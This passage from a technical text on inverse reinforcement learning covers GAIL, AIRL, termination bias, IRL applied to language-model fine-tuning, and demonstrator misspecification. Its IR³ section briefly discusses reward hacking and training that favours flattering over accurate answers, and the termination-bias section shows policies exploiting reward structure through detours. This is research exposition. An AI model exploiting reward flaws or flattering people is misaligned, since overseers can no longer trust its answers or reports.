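With a reward of −1 per kilometre, sampling the three routes equally often gives weights of 0.406, 0.149 and 0.055, whose average is 0.203, the correct value of $Z$. But suppose the sampler takes the 4 km route 98% of the time and the other two 1% each. More than a third of 50-sample batches will then contain only the 4 km route. From such a batch, the estimate of $Z$ is 0.019 and the estimated average trip is 4 km. The gradient should be zero at the correct weight, but this batch gives 2.425 − 4 = −1.575, which moves the weight away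 from its correct value.

The best sampler is the soft-optimal policy itself, because then every trajectory has the same weight. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, approached this ideal gradually by training the sampler alongside the reward. Their algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy on the robot and add the new trajectories to all the earlier ones.
2. Update the reward network, using the demonstrations for the first term of the gradient and the weighted samples for the second.
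3. Improve the policy a little under the new reward plus an entropy bonus, without letting it change too much at once.

The policy only has to produce trajectories that are likely under the current reward, so that the estimate of $Z$ includes them. It never has to be optimal for that reward.

The method also needed several additions. When no sample in a small batch resembled the demonstrated trajectories, the learner could raise the reward of those trajectories without limit, because the estimate of $Z$ did not change. Finn and colleagues prevented this by adding demonstrations to the samples. They also penalised costs that changed unevenly along a trajectory or rose during a demonstration. The second penalty builds in the assumption that the task consists of steady progress toward a goal.

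They tested the method on a PR2, a two-armed research robot. For each task, a person guided the arm by hand through 25 to 30 demonstrations. One task was to place a plate gently in a dish rack. A cost function the researchers wrote themselves made the robot move so aggressively that it cracked a plate. The other task was to pour almonds into a cup visible only through a camera. They compared the method with relative entropy IRL, which used a similar neural cost but did not adapt its sampler.

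| Task | Relative entropy IRL | Guided cost learning, policy trained with the cost | Guided cost learning, new policy trained on the finished cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a plate | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring almonds | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |

The pouring policy never succeeded with a simple linear cost in place of the neural one, which is good evidence that the neural reward and the adaptive sampler helped. The result in the last column matters more to anyone who wants the reward itself. When the robot trained a new policy on the finished pouring cost, its success rate fell from 84.7% to 34%. Finn and colleagues concluded that the learned costs for complex skills explained the demonstrations only locally, and suggested keeping the policy and discarding the cost. This is sensible if the goal is to get a robot to pour almonds, but it gives up the main reason for inferring a reward, which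 was to reuse it elsewhere.

### Learning a reward by classification

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks trained against each other. A generator produces samples, and a *discriminator* estimates the probability that a sample came from the real data. If the data have distribution $p$ and the generator has distribution $q$, the best possible discriminator outputs $p/(p+q)$.

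Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, showed that guided cost learning is a GAN of a special kind. The policy is the generator, and its probabilities are known, so the discriminator only has to learn $p$. Giving $p$ the MaxEnt form leads to

$$D(\tau) = \frac{\exp(r_\theta(\tau))/Z}{\exp(r_\theta(\tau))/Z + q(\tau)}$$

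They proved that the value of $Z$ that minimises the classification loss is the importance-sampling estimate of the partition function. At that value, the loss has the same gradient as the MaxEnt objective. The generator's objective is again expected reward plus entropy.

In the three-route example, suppose the policy still picks each route a third of the time. The best discriminator outputs 0.67 for the 2 km route, 0.42 for the 3 km route and 0.21 for the 4 km route. The corresponding log-odds are 0.69, −0.31 and −1.31. They fall by one with each extra kilometre, so the reward of −1 per kilometre can be read from them without summing over the routes.

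If a policy's probabilities are easy to compute, it can be fitted directly by likelihood, which is called behavioural cloning. Finn and colleagues argued that learning a reward first and then training the policy on it can still give better behaviour when the policy is too simple to represent everything the demonstrators do. Suppose half the drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, and the policy can produce only a single bell curve of steering angles. Fitting by likelihood centres the curve between the two, on the obstacle. A flexible reward can represent both good paths, and a policy trained on that reward will tend to settle on one of them, so its behaviour is less varied than the demonstrators'.

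### What the discriminator converges to

Classifying whole trajectories worked badly in practice. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, attributed this to high variance and overfitting. Their method, AIRL, classifies single state-action pairs:

$$D(s,a) = \frac{\exp f(s,a)}{\exp f(s,a) + \pi(a\mid s)}$$

The policy's training reward is $\log D - \log(1-D)$, which simplifies to $f(s,a) - \log\pi(a\mid s)$. Maximising its sum means maximising $f$ plus an entropy bonus.

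If training succeeds, the policy equals the demonstrator's policy $\pi_E$ and the discriminator can only guess, so $D = 1/2$ everywhere. Then $\exp f(s,a) = \pi_E(a\mid s)$, and therefore

$$f(s,a) = \log\pi_E(a\mid s) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

This difference is the *soft advantage*, which measures how good an action is compared with the soft value of the state. It is also the log-probability reward from the previous section. For the driver, the unrestricted version of AIRL would therefore converge to −0.408 for the direct road and −1.094 for the 1 km road, and it would fail in the same way when the roads changed.

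To get a reward that transfers, Fu and colleagues split $f$ into two networks:

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

The network $h$ is meant to absorb the shaping, leaving the reward in $g$. When outcomes are certain and the true reward depends only on the state, the soft advantage is $r(s) + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$, which has exactly this form. In that case, $g$ provably equals the true reward up to a constant and $h$ equals $V$ up to a constant, provided the states meet the linking condition from the previous section. If the true reward depends on the action, the split between $g$ and $h$ can be wrong even when the imitation is perfect.

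The main test of transfer used a simulated four-legged robot called the ant. The researchers learned a reward from an ant that ran normally, then shrank and disabled two of its legs and trained a new policy on the learned reward. That policy scored 130.3 on average over five runs, only about 40% of the 315.5 scored by a policy trained on the true reward. A policy that another method had learned on the intact ant scored −58.8 when reused on the altered one, so the learned reward transferred but the policy did not.

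The restriction to states also had a cost when nothing changed. With 50 demonstrations and no transfer, the average scores on two of the four benchmark tasks were:

| Method | Ant | Half-cheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminator on whole trajectories | 460.6 | −670.7 |
| GAIL | 1358.7 | 1642.8 |
| AIRL, reward from state and action | 1238.6 | 1839.8 |
| AIRL, reward from state only | 1089.3 | 891.9 |
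| Demonstrator | 1537.9 | 1811.2 |

On the half-cheetah, a two-legged running robot, the version whose reward could transfer earned less than half as much as the version whose reward could not.

### GAIL: imitation without a reward

GAIL, the second method in the table, is older than AIRL and aims to imitate the demonstrator without inferring a reward. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, studied the policy that results from running causal-entropy IRL and then reinforcement learning on the inferred reward. If the reward can be any function of state and action, that policy has the same *occupancy measure* as the demonstrator, meaning that it encounters each state-action pair as often as the demonstrator does (with later steps discounted). One can therefore imitate by matching occupancy measures directly.

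GAIL does this with an ordinary discriminator $D(s,a)$ whose formula does not include $\pi(a\mid s)$. The policy learns to produce state-action pairs that the discriminator classifies as the demonstrator's. At convergence, $D$ is 1/2 everywhere in both GAIL and AIRL. AIRL still has $f$, which then equals $\log\pi_E$, but GAIL has only the constant $D$, which leaves no reward to inspect or reuse.

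Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. It almost always reached at least 70% of the demonstrator's performance on the harder tasks. On the humanoid, the most complex, it matched the demonstrator with every number of demonstrations they tried, while behavioural cloning never got above 60%. Cloning needed less data than GAIL on one task, reaching a target with a simple arm.

The comparison put cloning at a disadvantage because the researchers gave the learners only about 50 state-action pairs from each demonstration. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) repeated this procedure, keeping every twentieth step. They noted that it is meant to make imitation harder, and that cloning is competitive with GAIL when the demonstrations are complete. GAIL also needs up to 25 million steps of practice in the environment on these tasks, while cloning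 needs none.

### Success without learning

Kostrikov and colleagues found a more serious problem with how researchers measured success. GAIL often trains its policy on the reward $-\log(1-D)$, where $D$ is the estimated probability that a state-action pair came from the demonstrator. This reward is always positive, and it stops when an episode ends, which is equivalent to a reward of zero from then on. The policy therefore gains from prolonging the episode, whatever the discriminator has learned.

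They demonstrated this on the Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that must hop forward without falling. They fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5 for every state and action, so the policy received a constant reward of 0.69 per step. The policy still scored around 1,000, about a third of the demonstrator's score and better than behavioural cloning, even though its training used no demonstrations. Falling ends a Hopper episode, so a constant reward per step is enough to teach the robot to stay up.

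This effect, called *termination bias*, makes high scores hard to interpret on tasks where failure ends the episode, because some of the score may come from the sign of the reward. This doubt applies to GAIL's results on several walking robots, although the bias cannot easily explain a perfect match with the demonstrator.

On tasks where success ends the episode, the same positive reward encourages delay. Kostrikov and colleagues give an example with a start, a middle state and a goal. The demonstrator goes straight through, while another policy goes from the middle back to the start once before continuing to the goal. A fully trained discriminator gives a reward of zero for the step back, 0.69 for each move from start to middle, and 1.10 for the final move. With a discount factor of 0.99, the direct path earns 1.78 and the detour earns 2.44. The policy therefore learns to take the detour,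 even though the discriminator has correctly identified the step that the demonstrator never took.

Some versions use $\log D$ instead, which is always negative and so rewards ending the episode early. In the three-route network, an untrained discriminator would then give every road a reward of $-0.69$. The direct route uses one road and the others use two, so an agent would always choose the direct one. Because this is also the driver's favourite route, the agent would appear to have learned the driver's preference without using any trip data.

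AIRL's reward can have either sign, but the bias remains. Early in training, the discriminator easily recognises the policy's clumsy behaviour and gives it negative rewards, so the policy may learn to end the episode as soon as possible. Kostrikov and colleagues proposed treating the end of an episode as a state that lasts forever, and letting the discriminator learn its reward like any other. In a simulated task where a robot arm had to reach for blocks, the positive reward failed completely with 600 human demonstrations, while the corrected method learned quickly. For comparing algorithms, Gleave and Toyer recommend the simpler precaution of making all episodes the same length.

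### What replaced the adversarial methods

Kostrikov and colleagues also reused old experience, which reduced the practice needed by a factor of ten on average. A later method, IQ-Learn, replaced the two competing networks with a single learned function $Q$. The policy and the reward both follow from $Q$ through the soft Bellman equations.

In robotics, these methods did not become the standard way to learn from people. *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* describes current practice as either copying human demonstrations or maximising rewards that people have specified. The paper itself takes another approach. Its agent first practises reaching many goals that it sets for itself, and later infers a demonstrator's goal from one trajectory. If $r_g$ is the reward for pursuing goal $g$ and $Z_g$ is its partition function, Bayes' theorem gives

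$$P(g\mid\tau) \;\propto\; P(g)\,\exp\big(r_g(\tau) - \log Z_g\big)$$

The partition function corrects for how easy each goal is to reach. Many trajectories reach an easy goal by accident, so reaching it is weak evidence that the demonstrator wanted to. The paper proves that a related method without this correction systematically misidentifies what the demonstrator was doing.

### Fine-tuning a language model as trajectory likelihood

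The largest use of learning from demonstrations is now in language models. A model writes text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. In *supervised fine-tuning*, developers collect prompts with good answers and adjust the model to make those answers as probable as possible. For an answer with tokens $x_1,\dots,x_N$, the quantity to maximise is

$$\log P(x\mid\text{prompt}) = \sum_{i=1}^N \log\pi(x_i\mid \text{prompt}, x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

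For a language model, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and each answer is a trajectory. Supervised fine-tuning is therefore behavioural cloning.

Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the transitions in this problem are certain, because choosing a token always appends exactly that token. The trouble with luck that led to causal-entropy IRL can't arise, and the 2008 formula holds exactly:

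$$P(x\mid\text{prompt}) = \frac{\exp\big(\sum_i r(s_i,x_i)\big)}{Z(\text{prompt})}$$

where $s_i$ is the text before token $x_i$. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible answers of 100 tokens, so nobody could compute $Z$ by listing them. Fine-tuning doesn't have to, because the network outputs probabilities for one token at a time that already sum to 1.

### Reading a reward from the logits

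Before a language model produces probabilities, it computes a number called a *logit* for each possible next token. It then exponentiates the logits and divides by their sum. A soft-optimal policy computes its probabilities from $Q$ in the same way, so one can read the logits as $Q$ and the logarithm of the sum as $V$. *LC-ERD* (2026) gives a proof that ordinary next-token training has the same solutions as an inverse reinforcement learning problem solved from recorded data, and concludes that the logits are soft $Q$-values. Rearranging the soft Bellman equation then gives a reward for every token:

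$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma V(s')$$

This is attractive because it would provide a reward for each step of an answer without further training. But the logits are partly arbitrary. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens with logits of 2 and 1. The probabilities are 0.731 and 0.269, and $V$ is 2.31. Logits of 7 and 6 give the same probabilities but raise $V$ to 7.31, which lowers the previous token's reward by 5 (with $\gamma = 1$). Next-token training depends only on the probabilities, so it does not determine which pair of logits the network learns. The constant added to both logits is the free number for each state from the previous section.

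As with potential shaping, the arbitrary numbers cancel over a complete answer. With no discounting and a final value of zero, the rewards add up to

$$\sum_i r(s_i,x_i) = \log P(x\mid\text{prompt}) + V(\text{prompt})$$

The last term is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so the extracted reward ranks complete answers exactly as the model's own probabilities do. The reward may still help divide credit among the steps of an answer, but that division depends on the arbitrary numbers. To improve on plain fine-tuning, a method has to add something, such as a restriction on the reward or a comparison with text the model writes itself.

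### Comparing an inferred reward with plain fine-tuning

Wulfmeier and colleagues added a penalty on the size of the reward. They reformulated IQ-Learn so that it minimises the following quantity, averaged over the demonstrated tokens:

$$\lambda\big(V(s) + \log\pi(a\mid s) - \gamma V(s')\big)^2 - \log\pi(a\mid s)$$

The second term is the ordinary fine-tuning loss. The expression in brackets is the reward computed from the logits. With $\lambda = 0$, the method is ordinary fine-tuning, and a larger $\lambda$ ties the logits at each token more closely to those at the next.

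The penalty's effect is less direct than it looks from the formula. A very flexible network could often make the bracketed term zero by adjusting the arbitrary offsets in its logits, without changing any probability. This fails where several demonstrations share a beginning and then diverge. Any improvement must therefore come mostly from how the penalty affects what the network generalises from one text to another.

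They compared the method with plain fine-tuning on four tasks:

- GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems
- XSUM, which asks for very short summaries of news articles
- TLDR, which asks for summaries of online posts
- WMT22, English-to-German translation with 285 million examples

The models had between 250 million and 3 billion parameters, which was small even for 2024. The T5 models were tested on the first two tasks, and the paper describes their gains as "small but notable", with the clearest improvement in mathematics. On a small PaLM 2 model, the method also beat plain fine-tuning on every task except XSUM, which was not tested. The advantage was largest at low sampling temperatures, where the model mostly picks its most probable tokens.

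Variety increased more than quality, and at similar performance the model's answers resembled one another less. This is the opposite of what one would expect from the 2016 argument about adversarial training, though this form of IQ-Learn is not adversarial. Varied answers could help later training that compares several answers to one prompt, but Wulfmeier and colleagues did not test this.

The IRL method also resisted overfitting. On small subsets of XSUM, plain fine-tuning got worse as training went on, but the IRL method did not. The gains were larger for small datasets and for tasks with longer answers.

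An update took 4% to 44% longer than in plain fine-tuning, depending on the model's size. GAIL was slower and harder to train. It had to start from a T5 model that had already had plain fine-tuning, and it was very difficult to stabilise on PaLM 2.

The usual theoretical argument, which *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) still presents, is that the errors of cloning compound. This argument predicts a larger benefit. Foster and colleagues' reply does not fully apply here, because it assumes that the demonstrator never varies, which is not true of human writers.

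Language also removes one way IRL could help. A robot can practise getting back on course after it drifts, but a language model can't erase a wrong token, so it can never return exactly to the demonstrated text. Wulfmeier and colleagues offer this as the reason that letting the model learn from its own samples barely raised its accuracy in mathematics, though it made the answers more varied. A model that reasons at length can still notice a mistake and write a correction. The study's answers were too short for much of this, so its results may understate the benefit for longer reasoning.

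### How well the reward tracks quality

Wulfmeier and colleagues checked whether answers with higher inferred reward also scored better on each task's usual measure, because there is no known true reward for text to compare with. They used a version of the method that also learned from some of the model's own answers. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the inferred reward and the usual measure rank the answers in the same order.

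| Task and measure | IRL reward | Reward from plain fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| TLDR, words shared with a reference summary | 0.64 | −0.05 |
| WMT22, phrases shared with a reference translation | 0.43 | −0.05 |
| GSM8k, correct final answer | 0.17 | −0.02 |

Arbitrary offsets in the logits of a plainly fine-tuned model could explain the near-zero correlations in the last column, though the study does not test this. The IRL reward contains information that the reward from the fine-tuned model lacks.

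But the first two measures count overlap with a human-written text, so they mainly show that the reward is higher for answers that look like demonstrations. The correlation is weakest for mathematics, the only task in the table where an answer can resemble a good one and still be wrong. Wulfmeier and colleagues suggest that this is because correctness depends only on the last expression in the answer, while the reward covers every token. Whatever the reason, this reward would give a developer little help in selecting correct solutions.

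### Newer uses of an explicit reward

Demonstrations are still typically used for supervised fine-tuning, while human preferences and automatic checkers provide the rewards for reinforcement learning, according to Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026). In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, they ask whether demonstrations alone can also provide a useful reward.

Their method, PARED, returns to a short list of features, now measured on the whole response. A small discriminator learns to separate demonstrated responses from the model's own using only these features, and its score becomes the reward. Developers can use this reward to choose the best of several responses or to train the model further. Wiliński and colleagues report improvements in both uses, for a model without fine-tuning and for one already fine-tuned. The improvement on the fine-tuned model matters more for this comparison,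 because it means the demonstrations contained something that plain fine-tuning had not extracted. A reward built from a few features is also easier for a person to inspect than a reward for every token, but it can't represent anything outside those features.

Other researchers want a reward because they can combine it with different ones. *rePIRL* (2026) learns a reward for each token from an expert's written reasoning, though the paper acknowledges that one can learn a nearly optimal policy without this step. It argues that developers can add the recovered reward to a second one, such as a reward for brevity, to shorten a model's reasoning without making its answers worse. They could also add a reward for a type of question that neither the expert nor the model handles well. A cloned policy offers no comparable way to add a new aim while keeping the old ones.

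The original method also remains a baseline. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) trains a language model to solve arithmetic questions by chaining one to five calls to tools such as "add" and "divide". It compares its own approach with a MaxEnt objective that gives each demonstrator a separate temperature, so that less reliable demonstrators are modelled as noisier.

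A different use is to find out what an existing model has learned to pursue. Developers often train models with a reward based on human judgements, and a model may learn to exploit flaws in that reward, which researchers call *reward hacking*. *IR³* (2026) tries to reconstruct the reward from the change in behaviour. It treats the trained model $\pi_E$ as the demonstrator and the model before this training, $\pi_0$, as the reference:

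$$\pi_E(\tau\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(\tau\mid x)\,\exp\big(R(x,\tau)/\beta\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $\tau$ is a complete response and $\beta$ is a temperature. If training made one response ten times as probable and left another's probability unchanged, the first response's reward must be $2.30\beta$ higher.

To learn $R$, the method mixes one response from the trained model with several from the earlier one and trains a network to identify the trained model's response. The probability that response $i$ came from the trained model is proportional to $\pi_E(\tau_i\mid x)/\pi_0(\tau_i\mid x)$. By the formula above, this ratio equals $\exp(R(x,\tau_i)/\beta)/Z(x)$. Because $Z(x)$ is the same for every response in the set, it cancels, and the network doesn't have to estimate it.

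*IR³* acknowledges that many rewards can explain the same policy. This ambiguity is much smaller when each response is treated as a single action than when each token is. If the formula describes the training correctly and $\beta$ is known, the policy determines the differences in reward between responses to the same prompt, leaving unknown only a constant added to all of them. The reconstructed reward can therefore show that training favoured flattering answers to a question over accurate ones, but it can't show whether the model did better on that question than on another.

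## Costs the learner cannot see and demonstrators it misdescribes

MaxEnt IRL can learn the wrong reward even with unlimited data. The demonstrators may care about something outside the learner's features, or they may choose in a way the learner's model does not describe. In either case, fitting shifts the weights to compensate for the error, and they can end up describing preferences that nobody has.

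### A hazard outside the features

Suppose the 2 km route crosses a railway line at a broken barrier, and a hundred local drivers know about it. None takes the 2 km route, 70 take the 3 km route and 30 take the 4 km route, so they average 3.3 km. The learner's only feature is still distance.

If each extra kilometre multiplies a route's probability by $x$, matching the average requires

$$\frac{2 + 3x + 4x^2}{1 + x + x^2} = 3.3$$

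The solution is $x = 1.594$, and its logarithm is a weight of +0.466 per kilometre. The fitted reward therefore rises with distance, as if drivers preferred longer routes. The three routes average 3 km when equally likely, so any higher demonstrated average gives a positive weight. The resulting policy takes the three routes with probabilities 0.195, 0.310 and 0.495. If each crossing has a true cost of 50, the policy's expected crossing cost is about 9.75 per trip, while the drivers' was zero.

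The feature counts match perfectly, since both the drivers and the learner average 3.3 km. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee says that matching counts means matching reward, but only if the listed features make up the whole reward. Here the true reward is $w\,d(\tau) - 50\,h(\tau)$, where $d$ is the distance and $h$ is 1 if the route crosses the line. The difference in expected reward between the learner and the drivers is

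$$w\,(3.3 - 3.3) - 50\,(0.195 - 0) = -9.75$$

The guarantee covers only the first term, which is zero whatever $w$ is. The learner can't calculate the second term because it has no measure of $h$.

If someone adds the crossing to the list of features, the weight on distance becomes $\log(30/70)$, or −0.847 per kilometre. The weight on the crossing falls without limit because nobody crossed, which in effect forbids the crossing. Leaving out the crossing therefore gave the weight on distance the wrong sign. On a new map, a planner with that weight of +0.466 would favour detours, and the partition function would be infinite wherever drivers can circle a block.

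A careful analyst would catch this particular mistake, because under the fitted model the chance that none of 100 drivers takes the 2 km route is about 4 in 10 billion. The average log-probability of the trips is also only −1.03, hardly better than the −1.10 from treating all routes as equally likely. But someone who checked only the feature counts would miss it. On a map with hundreds of thousands of roads, many have no recorded trips, and most of those are harmless.

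A reward with a separate number for every road would fit the 0, 70 and 30 trips exactly and would avoid the crossing. This works only where there are recorded trips, because the number for one road cannot be applied to a broken barrier in another town.

### Information only the demonstrator had

A more flexible reward can't help if the records lack the relevant fact. Suppose the 2 km road has no broken barrier but floods on three days in ten. Drivers hear about the floods on the radio, so they take the 2 km route on dry days and the 3 km route on flooded days. The records contain only the routes, 70% of them short and 30% long. A learner can reproduce these proportions exactly and still drive into the water on 21% of trips, because its choice of route doesn't depend on the weather.

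*Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) describes drones that film traffic from above and record the positions and speeds of cars, but not the tail lights that drivers watch when deciding whether to brake. In a simplified version with yes-or-no variables, the right action depends on both the traffic and the tail light. The expert always chooses correctly and earns a reward of 1. In the drone's records, the expert's actions look like coin flips whatever the traffic is doing, so a learner that copies them perfectly acts at random and earns 0.5 on average. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) gives a similar example in which the driver hears car horns but the learner has only visual data.

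Zhang and colleagues also worked out when imitation is possible, using a diagram of which variables affect which. From the diagram alone, the learner can be sure of matching the expert's performance if and only if it can observe some set of variables that, once held fixed, leave nothing connecting the expert's action to the reward except the action's own effect. The tail light breaks this condition because it affects both the braking and whether braking was a good idea. If it affected only the braking, the clone would do as well as the expert on average. When the condition fails, imitation is sometimes still possible, depending on the probabilities in the data.

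A learner can also do worse by using a variable it observes. In an experiment based on highway recordings, Zhang and colleagues let the learner see the speed of the car in front and the braking of a car to the left. The left-hand car responded to the hidden tail light and to the weather, which also affected the reward. The learner's reward distribution differed from the expert's by 0.2937 (0 is a perfect match) when it used both inputs, and by 0.0018 when it ignored the left-hand car.

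Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, tested this on longer tasks and included methods from the maximum-entropy family. A simulated four-legged robot has to find its way through a windy maze. The expert knows which way the robot is facing, but the learner has only a compass, which the wind disturbs. In the demonstrations, the compass reading predicts the expert's turns partly because the wind affects both. The researchers then changed the wind and measured how often each learner reached the goal, with and without the compass as an input. One of the methods, SQIL, gives demonstrated steps a reward of 1 and the learner's own steps a reward of 0.

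| Method | Medium maze, with compass | Medium maze, without compass | Large maze, without compass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 0% | 77.9% | 39.8% |
| GAIL | 0% | 74.1% | 7.3% |
| SQIL | 0% | 90.7% | 45.0% |
| IQ-Learn | 0% | 84.3% | 58.9% |
| Expert | 87.6% | 87.6% | 55.9% |

With the compass, every method also scored 0% in the large maze. But when the wind blew as it had in the demonstrations, the learners with the compass did about as well as those without it, and sometimes better, so testing under the original conditions would not have revealed the problem.

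None of the learners had data on which way the robot was facing, but those without the compass still came close to the expert in the medium maze. So the missing information did little damage there by itself, and most of the damage came from the learners using the compass as a substitute for it. The experiment also favoured the remedy, because the researchers designed the mazes around this flaw and chose the inputs from a known causal diagram, which few real projects have. The remedy helped much less on a humanoid robot in a medium maze, where tremors took the place of wind. Cloning succeeded 5.4% of the time with the misleading sensor and 10.4% without it, compared with 33.8% for the expert.

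### Working out the missing information

Sometimes the learner can discover what the demonstrator knew. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) studies a game with five levers, one of which is correct for the whole episode. The expert knows which one it is and usually pulls it. The learner doesn't know, but it gets a "right" or "wrong" signal after each pull. The signal is sometimes false, but after enough pulls the learner should be able to identify the correct lever.

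Learners trained only on recordings often failed. For some settings of the noise, they pulled one lever at random and kept pulling it, and after 2,000 steps they were still right only a fifth of the time. In the recordings, every past pull came from someone who knew the answer, so a pull was strong evidence about the correct lever. Swamy and colleagues traced the failure to the learner treating its own pulls as the same kind of evidence. If the expert errs 10% of the time and the signal is false 40% of the time, a single pull counts 36 to 1 in favour of that lever over any other, while a "wrong" signal counts only 3 to 2 against it.

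The remedy is to treat the learner's own actions as carrying no information about the hidden fact. Learners that practise in the environment during training do this, and they matched the expert wherever the signals were enough to identify the lever. Swamy and colleagues count MaxEnt IRL and GAIL among such methods, so both have this advantage over plain cloning. But the guarantee requires that the learner can recover from its early mistakes. A wrong pull wastes one turn, whereas a driver who learns about a flood by entering it may not get another try. The hidden fact must also persist, because the history is of little use if that fact changes at every step.

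Some disturbances are hidden from both the learner and the expert. In *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025) distinguish this noise from facts that only the expert sees, and use earlier parts of each trajectory to correct for it.

### Seeing more than the demonstrator used

The learner can also go wrong when the records contain everything the demonstrator used. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a camera that shows both the road and a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A clone can predict braking very well from this light, but then fails on the road because it brakes only when the light is already on.

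In a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues, one policy saw the car's recent path and another did not. The policy with the history assigned a higher likelihood to withheld demonstrations, with a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989 (lower is better). But it drove worse, covering little more than half the distance the other policy did and averaging 6.49 collisions, compared with 3.38.

This differs from a hidden cost because more data of the right kind can resolve it. De Haan and colleagues trained policies that relied on different subsets of the inputs, then used a few questions to the expert, or a few trial runs with known rewards, to find the right subset. But researchers have needed a separate fix for most versions of the problem. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) reviews cases from driving and robot manipulation, and finds that no fix for one case has been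 shown to work for another. The general alternative is to keep asking the expert what to do in the states the learner reaches, which takes a lot of the expert's time.

### Harm that falls on other people

Now suppose the 2 km route has no hazard for the driver but passes a school, and the driver does not care about the people there. The driver takes it 66.5% of the time, as in the original example, and the learner infers a weight of −1 per kilometre. If each passing car does 50 units of harm to the people at the school, the harm averages about 33 units per trip.

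In this case, the inferred weight accurately describes what the driver wants. Adding "passes a school" to the features wouldn't help, because the best-fitting weight would be zero, which is correct for this driver. More trips by the same driver would only confirm it. Information about how the driving affects people at the school has to come from someone else, such as those people or a law that protects them.

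Even a perfect version of IRL would be limited, because a demonstrator's choices reveal a cost only to the extent that the demonstrator bears it or cares about the people who do.

### Defining robustness to a wrong model

The hundred drivers may instead have avoided the 2 km route because they didn't know it existed. If so, they were choosing between two routes, and the best-fitting weight is again −0.847 per kilometre. But a learner meant to serve these drivers should now take the 2 km route rather than avoid it. The same hundred trips support both conclusions, depending on what the learner assumes about how the drivers choose.

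Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analysed how much such assumptions matter. They describe a model of the demonstrator as a function from rewards to policies. Let $g$ be the function that describes how the demonstrator really behaves, and $f$ the one the learner assumes. If the true reward is $R^*$, the learner sees the policy $g(R^*)$ and looks for a reward $R_h$ with

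$$f(R_h) = g(R^*)$$

The learner has unlimited data, so there is no sampling error. Skalse and Abate used two standards to judge whether $R_h$ is close enough to $R^*$. The weaker one requires the two rewards to have the same optimal policies, and the stronger one requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

They call $f$ *robust to misspecification* with $g$ if four conditions hold:

- $f$ and $g$ are different.
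- Whenever $f(R_1) = g(R_2)$, the rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$ are equivalent by the chosen standard.
- Whenever $f(R_1) = f(R_2)$, they are also equivalent, so the learner would succeed if its model were right.
- $f$ can produce every policy that $g$ can, so the learner never sees behaviour that its model rules out.

The last condition is easy to meet and makes errors harder to notice. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* points out that the maximum-entropy model can fit any policy that gives every action some probability, so the learner gets a well-defined reward and a perfect fit even if the demonstrator does not behave as the model assumes.

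### What the standard models tolerate

Skalse and Abate applied this definition to three models. One assumes optimal behaviour. Another, which they call *Boltzmann-rational*, is the action-level model from the route-choice comparisons, with action probabilities proportional to $\exp(\beta Q^*)$. The last is the causal-entropy model. Their results say which demonstrators each model can misdescribe without harm:

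| Assumed model | Same optimal policies | Same ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | No wrong model tolerated | Not guaranteed even if the model is right |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any demonstrator who sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | Only a wrong $\beta$ |
| Causal-entropy | No simple description | Only a wrong temperature |

The Boltzmann-rational model tolerates the most misspecification by the weaker standard. Its learner uses only which action is most common in each state, so the exact frequencies do not matter. The causal-entropy model lacks this property because an action can be likely just because it has many continuations. In the earlier example with ten variants of the 4 km route, a driver who disliked distance took the 2 km route only 36.7% of the time.

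Both models tolerate a wrong temperature because it only rescales the inferred reward. This is reassuring, since the temperature is hard to measure.

The same paper proves that none of the three models tolerates a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities, even by the weaker standard, except that the discount factor can be wrong in environments where actions do not affect what happens next. The result applies to almost any sensible model, because it requires only that the model's output stay the same when the reward changes without altering the ranking of policies.

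### A small error in the discount factor

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, explain the result with an environment of three states. An agent at the start can go straight to the goal, or go to a middle state first and from there to the goal. Take any reward, and change it in two places. Add $\gamma_1 x$ to the step from the start to the middle, and subtract $x$ from the step from the middle to the goal. For an agent with discount factor $\gamma_1$, the value of the detour changes by

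$$\gamma_1 x - \gamma_1 x = 0$$

so its behaviour stays the same. This is potential shaping, with a potential of $x$ in the middle state and zero elsewhere. For an agent with discount factor $\gamma_2$, the value of the detour changes by

$$\gamma_1 x - \gamma_2 x = (\gamma_1 - \gamma_2)\,x$$

However close the two factors are, a large enough $x$ makes this change as large as one likes, in either direction.

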